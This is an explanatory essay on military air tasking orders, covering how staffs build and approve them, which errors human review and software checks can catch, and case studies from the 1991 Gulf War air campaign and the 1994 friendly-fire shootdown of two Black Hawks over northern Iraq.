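# Automated air tasking orders and the limits of human review

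## What an air tasking order contains and how a staff produces one

An air tasking order (ATO) is a document in which a military commander assigns missions, targets, times, call signs and support to every aircraft in an air operation, normally for a 24-hour period. The air component commander issues the order and commands all the air forces in a joint operation, in which land, sea and air forces serve under a single joint force commander. A headquarters staff, the air operations center, plans the operation, produces the order and supervises its execution. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and a mission may consist of several. A large campaign involves thousands of sorties a day, and in the Gulf War of 1991 the daily order ran to hundreds of pages.

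Nobody can read a whole document of that size between its completion and the first take-off. Commanders therefore approve something smaller, and staff officers use software to turn it into the order that crews fly. Whether this is safe depends on what each approving officer sees and which kinds of mistake anyone could find by looking at it.

### One entry and what it depends on

Staffs send the order as structured text. 5jotters' *How to read the ATO*, a training page by a flight-simulation group, shows the layout in miniature. Each line opens with the name of its type, slashes separate the fields, a hyphen marks an empty field and a double slash ends the line. One line names the unit and the next carries the mission data. Further lines, all optional, give the target, the refueling and the agency that controls the flight. An invented mission line in this layout might look as follows:

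`AMSNDAT/2417/PACKAGE K/HERON 21/2F16/AI/-/0915Z/DEPLOC:NORTH/ARRLOC:NORTH/2G12/-/34321//`

This is mission 2417, part of a larger group of aircraft called package K. Two F-16 fighters with the call sign HERON 21 take off at 09:15 to attack enemy supplies ("AI" stands for air interdiction) and return to the same base. With its target, refueling and control lines added, the entry holds these items:

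| Field | Invented value | What has to agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 901st Fighter Squadron, Base North | The squadron's aircraft and crews free that morning |
| Call sign | HERON 21 | Every other call sign in the order |
| Aircraft | Two F-16s | The weapons, and the distance to the target |
| Target | Fuel depot, eastern tank, with coordinates | The approved target list and the list of places that nobody may strike |
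| Time on target | 10:40 to 10:45 | The flights that escort the package or jam enemy radar |
| Weapons | Two 500-pound laser-guided bombs each | The stock at Base North, and the type of target |
| Tanker | MULE 11, at 10:00 and 24,000 feet | The tanker's own entry, and the airspace set aside for its orbit |
| Identification code | Mode 3, code 4321 | The code plan for the day |
| Frequency | 291.4 MHz, to the controller ORACLE | The controller's own entry and the radio plan |

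Most of what the right-hand column lists is not in the entry itself. Suppose a planner delays the attack by half an hour. HERON 21 now needs fuel at 10:30, when MULE 11 may be busy with another flight. The jamming aircraft will have turned for home, and somebody else may have the airspace over the depot. The entry for mission 2417 shows none of these problems. Preventing such clashes is called deconfliction, which means making sure that no two missions need the same airspace, tanker or frequency at the same time.

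Two companion documents contain much of what the entry leaves out. The airspace control order assigns blocks of airspace and routes, including the orbit where MULE 11 waits. The special instructions contain the standing rules and procedures, such as how to use identification codes, how to call for rescue and when a pilot may open fire. A crew has to read both with the tasking order, and the special instructions are the easiest of the three to skim. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Component Commander Handbook* (2023), a guide for the generals who hold that post, advises them to send out critical procedure changes as separate orders rather than bury them in the special instructions.

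### From guidance to assessment

The production cycle begins when the air component commander, after consulting the land and naval commanders, recommends how much of the air effort should go to each purpose. The joint force commander makes the final decision under US doctrine, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019). Strategy officers then write an air operations directive, which states the commander's intent, priorities and acceptable risk for one day's order. Under the U.S. Air Force's manual for air operations centers, *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), the air component commander approves the directive. The blank template is two pages long, so a commander can read the whole directive. But no missions exist at this point, so the approval covers only purposes.

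Next, the land, naval, air and special operations commands nominate targets, and a targeting team ranks them. The team must be able to link each target it keeps to a task, and that task to an objective, a method planners call strategies-to-tasks. It also draws a cut line across the list, and aircraft will probably reach only the targets above it. The chief of the combat plans division, a colonel, approves the draft, and the joint force commander or a board acting for that commander approves the final version. They see the complete list of targets but not which aircraft will go where, because nobody has decided that yet.

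That decision belongs to the next team, which writes the master air attack plan, the outline that matches targets with aircraft, weapons and times. The team also has to fit in tankers, escorts and attacks on enemy air defenses, using the aircraft that each service has offered (normally at least 36 hours before the order takes effect). The colonel reviews the plan, and the air component commander approves it before work on the detailed order starts. The commander sees a briefing based on the plan, which is itself normally a graphic. According to the U.S. Air Force handbook, the approval of the target list and this briefing are the last opportunity to shape the plan before publication. The handbook also urges commanders to demand enough detail and to resist staff who want to shorten the briefing to free up the schedule, which suggests that some staffs do.

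The outline gives reasons for the missions, which the finished order mostly lacks. The entry for HERON 21 lists a target and a time but not why the depot matters. Winkler (2006), in *The Evolution of the Joint ATO Cycle*, a staff-college thesis by an Air Force major, reports that during the Afghan campaign of 2001 planners and crews used the attack plan much more than the finished order, because the plan conveyed the commander's objectives and intended effects. The outline is therefore in one respect the better document to review, since a reviewer with only the full order could check every time and frequency in it but couldn't judge whether the missions served any purpose.

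The staff produces the detailed order, including most of its text, after the commander approves the plan. The attack planners check their missions a last time and export them to the production team's software. The production team then merges them with the airlift and tanker plans and with the plans of the other services and allied air forces. It adds the identification codes, imports the special instructions and works with the airspace managers to remove clashes. The finished order therefore contains entries added after the commander approved the plan. Several people check parts of the order. Airspace managers approve the airspace control order on behalf of whoever controls the airspace, usually the air component commander. Specialists validate their own passages of the special instructions, and each headquarters decides how senior an officer must approve them.

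The production team also releases the order. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, the team, led by a major or lieutenant colonel, checks the order's quality, sends it out and collects receipts. This is the only approval point at which the complete order exists. The team can see all of it, but its task under the manual is to check that the order is complete and correct in form, not to reconsider whether HERON 21 should be attacking a fuel depot. *Abbreviations and Acronyms*, an older joint glossary, says the order is normally transmitted 12 hours before the start of the day it covers.

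Squadrons that receive the order pick out their own entries and plan the flights in detail. This amounts to a second review, and it is a good one for some purposes. The pilots of HERON 21, for example, have good reason to notice a bomb that does not fit their aircraft. But each squadron checks only its own missions and the ones they touch, so none of them reviews the whole order.

During execution, the chief of combat operations approves changes to the order, and consults the air component commander when a change seems to depart from the commander's guidance. Duty officers work under the chief, often one for each type of aircraft, and should know the weapons, targets and tankers of the missions in their charge. The approving officer sees the proposed change and the current situation, but depends on the duty officers to know how the change would affect other missions. Even a simple redirection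 can go wrong, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that when a staff sends an aircraft to a new target, it must make sure that the bombs and fuses already on board suit that target.

Some missions have no target to approve in advance. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners sent many aircraft to a square of ground 30 miles on a side to search for targets or take directions from a controller. Winkler cites the air commander's statistics, in which these missions accounted for 15,592 of the aim points struck, nearly four-fifths of the total. For those attacks, the order specified who would be overhead and with what weapons. Someone else chose the target later, so no review of the order could have covered that choice.

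The cycle ends with assessment, in which analysts compare what the missions achieved with the objectives in the directive. They report to the air component commander and the joint force commander, who use the results in the next round of guidance. At this stage too, the senior officers see a summary. The handbook suggests that commanders also ask what percentage of the order was flown as planned, to help find gaps in the planning.

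### Why several orders are in preparation at once

Planning one order normally takes 72 to 96 hours, and the force needs a new one every day, so the staff has to work on several at once. A chart in *Joint Air Operations* gives each order five events (directive, target list, transmission, flying, assessment) and starts each new order a day after the last. On any given day, then, there are five orders, one at each event. The 2024 manual also has five. AIAI's *Air Tasking Order*, part of a University of Edinburgh institute's process model that draws on American documents of the 1990s, has three, with one in execution, one in production and one in planning. The difference may be mostly a matter of counting, since AIAI's list has no separate place for orders under assessment.

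Because the planning cycles overlap, Thursday's attack plan rests on what the staff knew on Tuesday, and Wednesday's missions may destroy the same target, lose the aircraft or move the front line. Winkler quotes the American air headquarters' review of the 2003 campaign, which found that a directive approved 60 hours ahead was often out of date before it reached the attack planners. He blames the sequence, in which each team waits for the one before it, and wants the teams to work in parallel. He also sees no good reason to plan in 24-hour units. However, land and naval forces build their own plans around a prompt order, and revising it every few hours would give them less to build on. An officer reviewing the plan can therefore approve one that was sound when the team wrote it but is out of date by the time of the briefing.

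### Assembling an order and choosing its missions

People have called air tasking orders "automated" both when software assembles an order from missions that people chose and when software chooses the missions. Mixing the two senses causes a good deal of confusion.

In the 2024 manual's procedure, planners choose the missions and a production team assembles them into the order. For example, planners decide that two F-16s will attack the depot at 10:40 and type this into a planning tool. The tool passes the mission to the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), the US software for building air tasking orders. There the production team keeps a database of bases, units, aircraft and call signs, merges the plans and produces the text. A program that chose missions would start from the target list and the available aircraft, then match aircraft to targets, set the times and assign the supporting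 flights.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A program that picks an unused identification code for HERON 21 is making a choice, though a trivial one. The choice of tanker matters more, because a shortage of tankers can determine which attacks take place. A workable test is to ask who or what decided which aircraft goes to which target and when.

With an assembled order, a planner chose to send HERON 21 to the depot and can explain why. The reviewer of the final text mainly has to check that the software and its operators carried that decision over correctly. If a program chose the mission, the reason is the objective its designers told it to maximize, applied to the data it had. Checking the text against the plan is then not enough, because no person has yet judged the plan.

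### Three kinds of error

The mistakes that can survive in an order fall into three kinds, and they differ in what it takes to find them.

A fault within one entry can be seen in the entry itself. The time on target may be earlier than the take-off, the tanker line may have no altitude, or the identification code may be 4891, which is invalid because Mode 3 codes use only the digits 0 to 7. A program can find such faults from the order alone because the fields have fixed positions and known formats. Murray and Quigley (2000), in *Automatically Generating a Distributed 3D Battlespace*, relied on the same regularity to turn the order's standard message text into a three-dimensional picture. Some faults also require a small reference table. For example, a program needs a list of the weapons an F-16 can carry to reject one it cannot.

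Two entries can conflict even when each is valid on its own. For example, two flights may be due at MULE 11 at the same minute, or HERON 21 may name a tanker that appears nowhere else in the order. People are bad at finding these conflicts in a long document. An order with *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,999,000 for 2,000 entries, and the two halves of a conflict may be hundreds of pages apart. A program can sort the entries by tanker, frequency or airspace and compare only those that overlap in time. To check airspace, it also needs the airspace control order, and it is harder for a program to apply rules that appear only as prose in the special instructions.

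A program that checks the order for conflicts still has two limits. First, some apparent conflicts are deliberate, such as when flights in a package share a frequency so they can talk to one another, and a person has to separate these from the real ones. Second, the program can compare only the flights listed in the order. The services may fly their own missions outside the joint plan. Doctrine says the order should include these missions for deconfliction, but if someone leaves one out, the program cannot detect its conflicts with other flights.

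The third kind of error is an entry that is well formed but wrong about the world. The coordinates may be valid, the times may work and the tanker may be free, but the building at that spot is not a fuel depot. Or the building was a depot last month but families now shelter in it, or friendly troops reached it overnight. This kind also includes a mission that hits the right tank but does not have the effect the planners predicted. No program can detect such an error from the order alone, because a true entry and a false one can have identical text.

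To catch a factual error in the order, a person or a program must check it against an outside source, such as a recent photograph, the list of protected sites, or a report from the ground. This helps only if the source is independent of the order. If the planners took a depot's coordinates from a target database and the checking program looks them up in the same database, the two will match regardless of what stands at that spot. Review by exception, the practice of checking only the items that a program or a colleague has flagged, works well for impossible codes and double-booked tankers. But a factual error usually raises no flag, so the reviewing officer has no occasion to look at it.

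## The Gulf War of 1991 and orders too long for one person to read

From 17 January to 28 February 1991, an American-led coalition fought an air campaign against Iraq, and a staff in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, wrote a new order for it every day. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts, coalition aircraft flew an average of 2,847 sorties a day, with a daily low of 2,311 and a high of 3,279. The staff had never worked on this scale. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who directed the planning, recalled that the system in place should have supported 1,500 to 2,000 sorties a day, or 2,400 at most. By about the tenth day he was asking for more than 3,000.

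Reports of the order's length differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1991), which appeared about a month after the ceasefire, describes a 600-page computer printout. The U.S. Air Force survey team put the order at about 1,000 pages on some days. Both may be right, since the number of sorties varied and the higher count may include special instructions that the lower one leaves out.

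In 1991, people chose the missions, mostly with pencil and paper. Automation was limited to assembling the order. A computer system held the missions, and operators used it to send them out in a standard format.

### From pencil draft to finished order

The planning cell began in August 1990 as a secret group of about thirty people, nicknamed the Black Hole, who worked apart from the regular staff. Glosson asked each participating unit for two people so that he had someone who knew each type of aircraft. The group wrote its first order on personal computers, printed it after hours on the regular staff's printers and had it carried by hand to trusted officers in each wing. In December the air component commander, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, merged the group with the regular planners. The cell then wrote the master attack plan for the whole campaign in a basement room of about 30 by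 50 feet. A separate division of the air operations center (then called the tactical air control center) turned that plan into the order.

The timetable allowed 34 hours from the first draft to transmission:

| Local time | Work |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 to 18:00 | The planning cell drafts the attack plan |
| Day 1, 18:00, to day 2, 04:30 | A night shift fills in a worksheet for each attack mission |
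| Day 2, from 04:30 | The order staff coordinate with units, tanker planners and airspace controllers, and type in the missions |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Last refueling and airspace entries are due |
| Day 2, 18:00 | The order goes out |
| Day 3, 05:00 | The order takes effect |

The attack plan started as handwritten sheets. Each line gave the time of an attack, a mission number, the target's reference number, a short target code, a description, and the number and type of aircraft. Planners typed the plan into a personal computer, and Glosson signed it. The plan did not include refueling, so the order staff had to add it afterwards. This was very difficult because so many aircraft needed fuel in crowded airspace.

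Specialists in particular aircraft worked the night shift and added most of the detail, including weapons, aim points, call signs and supporting flights. The B-52 specialist, for example, went through the bomber targets with intelligence officers in a quick "sanity check" for glaring errors. He then arranged escorts, completed the worksheet and telephoned the bomber units to tell them what to expect. The shift had no written checklist, but it reviewed individual entries fairly well because each specialist had a limited number of missions to consider and knew what the aircraft could do.

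Operators of the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS) then typed the missions from the worksheets into the system, which broadcast the finished order to units that had a terminal. CAFMS mainly stored and distributed the order, and people still had to coordinate the missions in it. According to the U.S. Air Force survey team, no part of the center used interactive software. Planners followed the campaign on hand-drawn charts and updated the attack plan by hand.

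A mission could be copied from a pencil sheet to a personal computer and a worksheet, then from the worksheet to CAFMS, and each step could introduce a mistake. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, the chief attack planner, still thought abolishing the worksheets would have been riskier, because everyone already knew the form. A more serious weakness was that the order staff usually did not see the attack plan. They worked apart from the planning cell and knew few of its people, so they could check their typing against the worksheets but not against what Glosson had signed.

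Senior officers looked at the order too. Horner examined it in the morning and at noon presented the next day's order to officers from the other services. But under the timetable, the last refueling and airspace entries were not due until 14:00, so the noon version was unfinished. That left four hours to read the completed order before it went out at 18:00.

### Delivery to bases and aircraft carriers

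In August 1990 few bases had CAFMS terminals. The staff sent orders by secure telephone and modem, with Saudi fax machines and a Saudi logistics network as backup, and soon asked for small jets to fly copies to several bases. The courier flights continued throughout the war, even after CAFMS became the main channel, because if CAFMS had failed for a few hours, the staff could not have distributed the order in time.

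The carriers had no CAFMS terminals. A carrier may move between regions, and the European version of the software did not work with terminals in the Pacific. The services had already tested a solution in a 1989 exercise, when they installed CAFMS on the command ship USS Mount Whitney and successfully sent it a 1,000-sortie order by satellite. Neither service asked for the system on other ships afterward.

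The Navy therefore had to improvise, and it tried at least five ways to get the order to the fleet. The military's general message network was too slow. The order was too long for the worldwide command computer network, whose satellite link was unreliable. Staff also sent the order from a personal computer to the Pentagon for relay to the fleet, and they tried converting it to a Navy message format and punching it on paper tape, but both methods took too long. The fastest method was to fly a copy out on an S-3, a jet that can land on a carrier.

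Late orders were a further problem. On 23 January Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, the naval commander, wrote to Horner that the delays had been driving everyone "to distraction" since the third day. Horner had had orders prepared in advance for only the first two days, because he wanted the planners to learn to cope with a changing war, so the third day's order was the first that the staff had to produce on the daily cycle, at full scale and in wartime.

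Horner replied that his staff were trying to get the order to units 12 hours before it took effect. Even an order sent on schedule at 18:00 missed that goal by an hour. Any further delay gave squadrons less time to plan their flights, and so gave pilots less time to notice errors in their own entries.

### Changes after release

Before the war, the staff had planned to accept no changes to an order after 11:00 on the second day. The December reorganization removed that deadline. Glosson expected to receive bomb damage reports faster than the normal process allowed, and he wanted to use them to redirect missions at once.

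On 13 February an officer noted sarcastically in the center's log that the order had gone out on time but had required 231 changes. That is about one change for every twelve sorties, based on the average number flown, although a single change might affect several aircraft or just a refueling time. A separate logbook recorded changes made after publication. One entry for 2 February is numbered 58 and one for 9 February is numbered 38, so there were probably at least that many changes on those days. The true totals may be higher, because the U.S. Air Force survey team doubted the logbook's accuracy and found that it did not cover every change.

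A change to one mission often meant work for several units. If Horner moved the take-off time of an attack, the duty staff had to tell the attacking unit, its escorts, the tankers and the air defense controllers. In the first week of the war, the staff introduced a change sheet to make sure someone had told everyone concerned.

Some changes bypassed the order. Glosson both directed the planning and commanded the fighter wings, so he could telephone a wing and give it new instructions. Deptula thought the arrangement highly successful because the person who understood the plan also controlled its execution. After the war, representatives of the units complained in an Air Force bulletin that frequent changes had caused confusion, while Horner believed that Glosson's calls had done no harm. The calls did make review harder, because someone reading the order could not know which parts a call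 had already replaced.

### A mismatch between the signed plan and the order

The survey team traced one attack through the surviving documents. The order for 2 February sent twenty F-111F bombers against H-3 and H-2, two airfields in western Iraq. Planners identified each target by their own short code and by the intelligence agencies' reference number. In the first pencil draft, the code for one four-aircraft mission stood for the chemical weapons bunkers at H-3, but the reference number beside it was for the airfield's general facilities. A second pencil draft repeated the mistake.

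The night shift corrected the number on the worksheets, which assigned four aircraft to the chemical bunkers, twelve to the hardened aircraft shelters at H-3 and four to the shelters at H-2. But after the worksheets had gone to the order staff, the planning cell printed three more versions of the attack plan. These versions repeated the wrong reference number and assigned all sixteen aircraft bound for H-3 to the chemical bunkers. Glosson signed the last version, but the published order followed the worksheets, so most of the crews bound for H-3 received different targets from the ones he had approved.

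Apparently no one told the order staff. The logbook shows only one later change for the whole group of aircraft, to the refueling of a jamming aircraft. Two of the four bombers sent to the chemical bunkers hit them, and the other two had laser or radar trouble. The crews of five other aircraft reported hits at H-3. Some did not specify what they had struck, and one named both the shelters and a chemical bunker. Cloud prevented the attack on H-2. The survey team could not establish whether the aircraft had hit the targets in the plan or those in the order.

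Nobody could have found this mismatch by reading the order alone, because its entries were well formed and its missions did not conflict with one another. A reader also needed the signed plan, which the people who assembled the order did not normally receive. A program with both documents could easily have found the mismatch just by comparing the targets listed for each mission number.

The survey team chose this attack and one other at random, and in the other case the plan and the order agreed. If only one group of missions in a hundred had contained such a mismatch, two random picks would have had about a 2% chance of including one. That suggests mismatches were more common than one in a hundred, but two cases are far too few to estimate the rate, and the team also wanted cases that would illustrate the difficulties of controlling a campaign.

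In the other case, eight pairs of F-15E fighters were to receive their targets in flight from a radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground. Two pairs never took off because crews or aircraft were unavailable, and three could not get targets from the radar aircraft. Two of those three attacked backup targets listed in the order, and the third waited 20 minutes for another controller to find it a target. Only three of the eight missions went as planned, although the order was correct.

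### The Marines, the Navy and the Air Force's reply

The Marines wanted aircraft available to support their own troops at short notice. Lieutenant General Royal Moore, who commanded their aviation, said after the war that he had "kind of gamed" the air tasking process because it responded poorly to a fast-moving battle. He entered an enormous number of sorties in the order, enough to have aircraft in the air every seven minutes, and then canceled many of them. This gave him the flexibility he wanted, but it filled the order with flights that the Marines might not intend to fly. To everyone else, these looked like ordinary missions that needed airspace and support.

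A Navy captain who visited the fleet reported a different objection. Several naval officers disliked flying missions under instructions that their own staffs had not written, though the captain conceded that the Navy had no alternative to the order. An Air Force liaison officer found naval staff searching its procedural documents for hidden agendas. The officer also said that they created a category of "fleet defense" sorties to strike targets that they thought were important but the regular process ignored. Arthur similarly complained in his letter that nobody had targeted the Iraqi aircraft that threatened his ships.

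Horner shared the concern about those aircraft but answered that the campaign followed the priorities of the joint force commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, which ranked Iraq's leadership, weapons facilities and command posts above its forces in Kuwait. Horner also defended the need for a common order. The coalition had adopted the Saudi air defense system, which needed a daily list of flights to operate safely.

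Lieutenant Colonel Robert Duncan, who had served on the planning staff in Riyadh, defended the system more fully in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support* (1993). He considered the word "order" somewhat misleading, because before assigning missions the staff asked each force through its liaison officers what it could contribute and which targets suited it best. He also argued that the system was quick. Controllers could have aircraft over a new target within 5 to 15 minutes of its detection, and when someone spotted six Iraqi bombers being loaded at an airfield, an attack followed within two hours.

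These examples show that the coalition could react, but not that the order itself was responsive. Controllers achieved the short times by diverting aircraft that were already flying. The Air Force kept a constant flow of aircraft over the battlefield for this purpose, much like Moore's sorties every seven minutes. The order supplied the aircraft, and controllers could choose the targets later, when no review could cover those choices, as in the search missions of 2003.

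The campaign's success is also weak evidence that the process was sound. Horner acknowledged that Iraq never pressed him hard enough that he had to choose which of several ground units to help. At the end of 1991 the Air Force chief of staff, General Merrill McPeak, said publicly that command and control might have collapsed in really difficult combat.

### How much of an order one person can check

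A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows why nobody could just have read the order more carefully. Suppose an order has 2,000 entries, five of which have a fault visible within the entry, and a reader needs 30 seconds per entry and never misses such a fault.

Reading the whole order would take 16.7 hours without a break. On the 1991 timetable, a reader who started when the order went out at 18:00 would finish at 10:40 the next morning, nearly six hours after it took effect. In the four hours before release, the same reader could read 480 entries, or about a quarter of the order.

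This covers only faults within single entries. To find conflicts between entries by checking every pair, the reader would have to make 1,999,000 comparisons. At one second each, that would take 555 hours, or 23 days without a break.

Reading a random sample is much quicker, but it answers a different question. A sample of 200 entries takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. It has a 10% chance of containing any given faulty entry. The chance that it contains at least one of the five is

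1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. More often than not, then, the reader finds nothing and the order still has five faults. Sampling is even worse at finding conflicts, because both halves have to be in the sample. For a given pair the chance is

(200 × 199) / (2,000 × 1,999) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%.

A sample can still reveal that an order has many faulty entries. If 100 of the 2,000 entries were faulty, a sample of 200 would almost certainly contain several of them. But if only 28 were faulty, a sample of that size would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Sampling can therefore help a commander judge the general quality of the staff's work, but it is of little use for finding out whether a particular order contains one dangerous mistake.

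### What changes when specialists and units share the work

Dividing the order among several readers solves the problem of time. Ten people with 200 entries each finish in 1 hour and 40 minutes, and between them they find all five faulty entries. The squadrons do something similar when each studies its own missions. Conflicts are another matter, because the two halves now usually go to different people:

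| Readers | Entries each | Time each | Pairs that a single reader can compare | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | 1,999,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 199,000 | 10% |
| 40 | 50 | 25 minutes | 49,000 | 2.5% |

When ten readers divide the order, the two entries in 1.8 million pairs go to different people. Dividing it among more readers lets the staff find faults within entries faster, but they can see fewer of the conflicts between entries.

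How the readers divide the order matters a good deal. If each reader takes a few squadrons, two squadrons that have booked the same tanker for the same minute may go to different readers, and each booking will look fine on its own. A tanker planner could instead read only the refueling lines of all 2,000 entries and see both bookings. At five seconds per entry, this takes under three hours. The 1991 staff combined the two methods to some extent. Aircraft specialists and units checked whole missions, while tanker planners and airspace controllers followed one shared resource across many missions.

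That combination still leaves gaps, especially after a change. If a planner delays an attack at the last moment, the aircraft specialist sees that the bombers can make the new time, and the tanker planner sees no double booking in the refueling schedule, which still shows the old time. Both specialists have done their checks correctly, but nobody has compared the two times. In 1991, changes that planners had not coordinated caused similar errors in target times, targets and mission support, and those errors reached the units.

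Other gaps arose because groups followed different conventions. The F-15E wing wrote positions in degrees, minutes and seconds, while controllers on the radar aircraft used degrees and decimal minutes. If a latitude ends in 34, those digits represent about 1,050 meters when read as seconds but about 630 meters when read as hundredths of a minute. A pilot who forgot to convert would look about 420 meters from the right place.

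Some conflicts involved information that was not in the order. Ground commanders drew a line on the map beyond which aircraft could attack more freely, with less need for close coordination with troops. On 17 February the air operations center learned that an Army corps had moved its line three minutes earlier. The same day, a Marine officer gave five minutes' notice of another move. Duncan, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimated that it took 30 to 45 minutes to keep aircraft clear when ground forces wanted to fire beyond the line. An aircraft could therefore follow the order correctly and still fly into an area where the rules had just changed.

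Better software could have closed some of these gaps. In December 1990 the Air Force delivered two new airborne command posts with the order on an optical disk instead of a paper copy, which one general compared to a phone book. The crew could search and sort it in many ways, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Sorting helps with conflicts between entries, but it would not have revealed the mismatch over H-3 unless the crew also had the signed attack plan. The U.S. Air Force survey team concluded that the center needed an interactive, automated process for planning and developing the order, and faster damage reports to feed into it. The Air Force eventually responded to this experience with TBMCS.

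## Two fatal errors that passed review: northern Iraq in 1994 and Belgrade in 1999

The mistakes in the 1991 orders mostly wasted the coalition's time and fuel or caused it to miss targets. Two later mistakes killed people, and official inquiries traced both in enough detail to show where the checks failed. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. On 7 May 1999 a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

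People, rather than software, chose the missions in both cases. Computers mattered only because staff used them to store codes, schedules and coordinates for others to look up.

### The helicopters' entry in the order

The Black Hawks belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries began in April 1991 to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The Army helicopters flew from Turkey to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq, and from there carried officers to Kurdish villages.

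After the shootdown, an Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, then reviewed the board's work. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the daily air tasking order listed flying times and identification codes for all the task force's aircraft, but the staff had entered the helicopters' times only "as required" because the Army's schedule was uncertain. Major General James Andrus, the accident board's president, wrote in an opinion reprinted by GAO that the order held little detail about the helicopters' activities. Other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only by radio. The helicopter crews reported to an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, and its controllers were expected to pass the information on.

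The missing times were more dangerous because the airspace control order barred aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had searched it for enemies. On 14 April the F-15s were assigned that search. A pilot who knew the rule and read "as required" would reasonably have expected to find no friendly aircraft there. But Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters had an official exception because they went to Zakhu so often, and that nobody had told the fighter pilots. By the time the F-15s reached the border, the Black Hawks had been in the zone for about an hour and were on their way from Zakhu to Irbil, much deeper inside it.

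### Which identification codes the crews used

A military aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to a coded signal from another aircraft. The reply can take several forms, called modes, and three of them mattered that day:

| Signal | Setting for the no-fly zone | What the helicopters transmitted | What happened in the F-15s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode I, a general code with 32 settings | 52 | 42, the code for flights over Turkey | The pilots reported no reply |
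| Mode II, a separate code for each aircraft | Listed in the day's order | The correct code | The lead pilot had planned to rely on Modes I and IV |
| Mode IV, an encrypted signal | A key shared by friendly aircraft | Investigators could not establish this | The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second, then none |

The F-15 pilots changed their Mode I setting to 52 as they approached the zone. The helicopter crews apparently didn't know that the zone had its own code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the code for outside the zone while flying in it and that nobody had corrected them. The order specified the right code, and both codes were valid settings, so no check of the order's format could have revealed the problem.

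It is less clear that this habit contributed to the deaths. Andrus concluded that the F-15s received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. An Air Force task force later found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, his F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply on two of his four attempts, whatever the code. GAO agreed. The AWACS was receiving both signals from the helicopters at the same time, and neither investigation could explain why the F-15s had not. The lead pilot's account had also changed. On the day of the shootdown he reported a positive Mode IV reply, but nine days later he described it as a momentary anomaly.

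Checking Mode II might have prevented the confusion over codes. The airspace control order named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft in the zone, and the helicopters were sending the Mode II codes listed in the tasking order. But the lead pilot had specified Modes I and IV in his briefing.

### Who could have noticed the missing flight times

F-16 fighters sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters, so the leader of at least one F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule. The F-15s did not fly such low missions, and their squadron leader had made no similar effort. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, the commander of the whole task force, flew with the F-16s and saw the helicopter schedule at their briefings. Leveson and colleagues write that he assumed every squadron received the same information. He also rode in the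 helicopters as a passenger and came to believe that the AWACS tracked them well.

Pilkington checked conscientiously, but the briefing he attended was better than the others because one officer had fixed a defect in the order locally. The fix protected that squadron but also hid the defect from Pilkington, the person best placed to correct it for everyone.

The Army and Air Force staffs had a chance every week to find the gap in helicopter flight information. The Army sent a weekly helicopter schedule, but it was too incomplete for planning. Daily reports updated it, but they arrived too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air staff. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. A reorganization after September 1991 had abolished the task force's post for coordinating the two staffs,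 and nothing replaced it. In Andrus's opinion, neither the task force staff nor the air staff had asked for timely flight details.

The AWACS controllers had the last chance to catch the error. They knew the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying east. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but no controller told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. The controller tracking the Black Hawks had heard them give their destination by a code word, but he did not know which town it meant and did not look it up. He thought they were still near the border.

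A program could have found the missing times, because the field held the words "as required" instead of a clock time. If the program had treated those words as "at any time of day", it would have reported a possible clash between the helicopters and every fighter patrol, every day. The task force had flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, so staff who saw the same warning every day would probably have learned to dismiss it.

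Commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the order within 24 hours of the shootdown. That suggests the staff could have obtained at least approximate times earlier if someone had insisted.

### Individual failures and practical drift

Investigators disagreed about how much the organization was to blame. The Air Force task force, which drew on more than 120 people in six commands, concluded that the accident did not point to a larger Air Force problem. It found that individuals had failed in two ways. The AWACS crew did not give the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified their target.

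The airspace control order required pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who had authority to stop an attack. The F-15 pilots did not do so. GAO heard that about a week earlier F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he told them to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. On 14 April the lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman looked for two or three seconds and did not say that he had been unable to identify them. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the fighters, which had time to fly back to Turkey, refuel and return before the helicopters could have left the zone.

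Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, looked for causes beyond the two crews. In his book *Friendly Fire*, he uses the term "practical drift" for the way daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. The handling of the helicopters fits this description. The controller for flights to and from the zone was supposed to hand each aircraft over to another controller when it entered, but AWACS crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border. Skipping the handover saved effort and was harmless as long as the helicopters kept to their usual routes.

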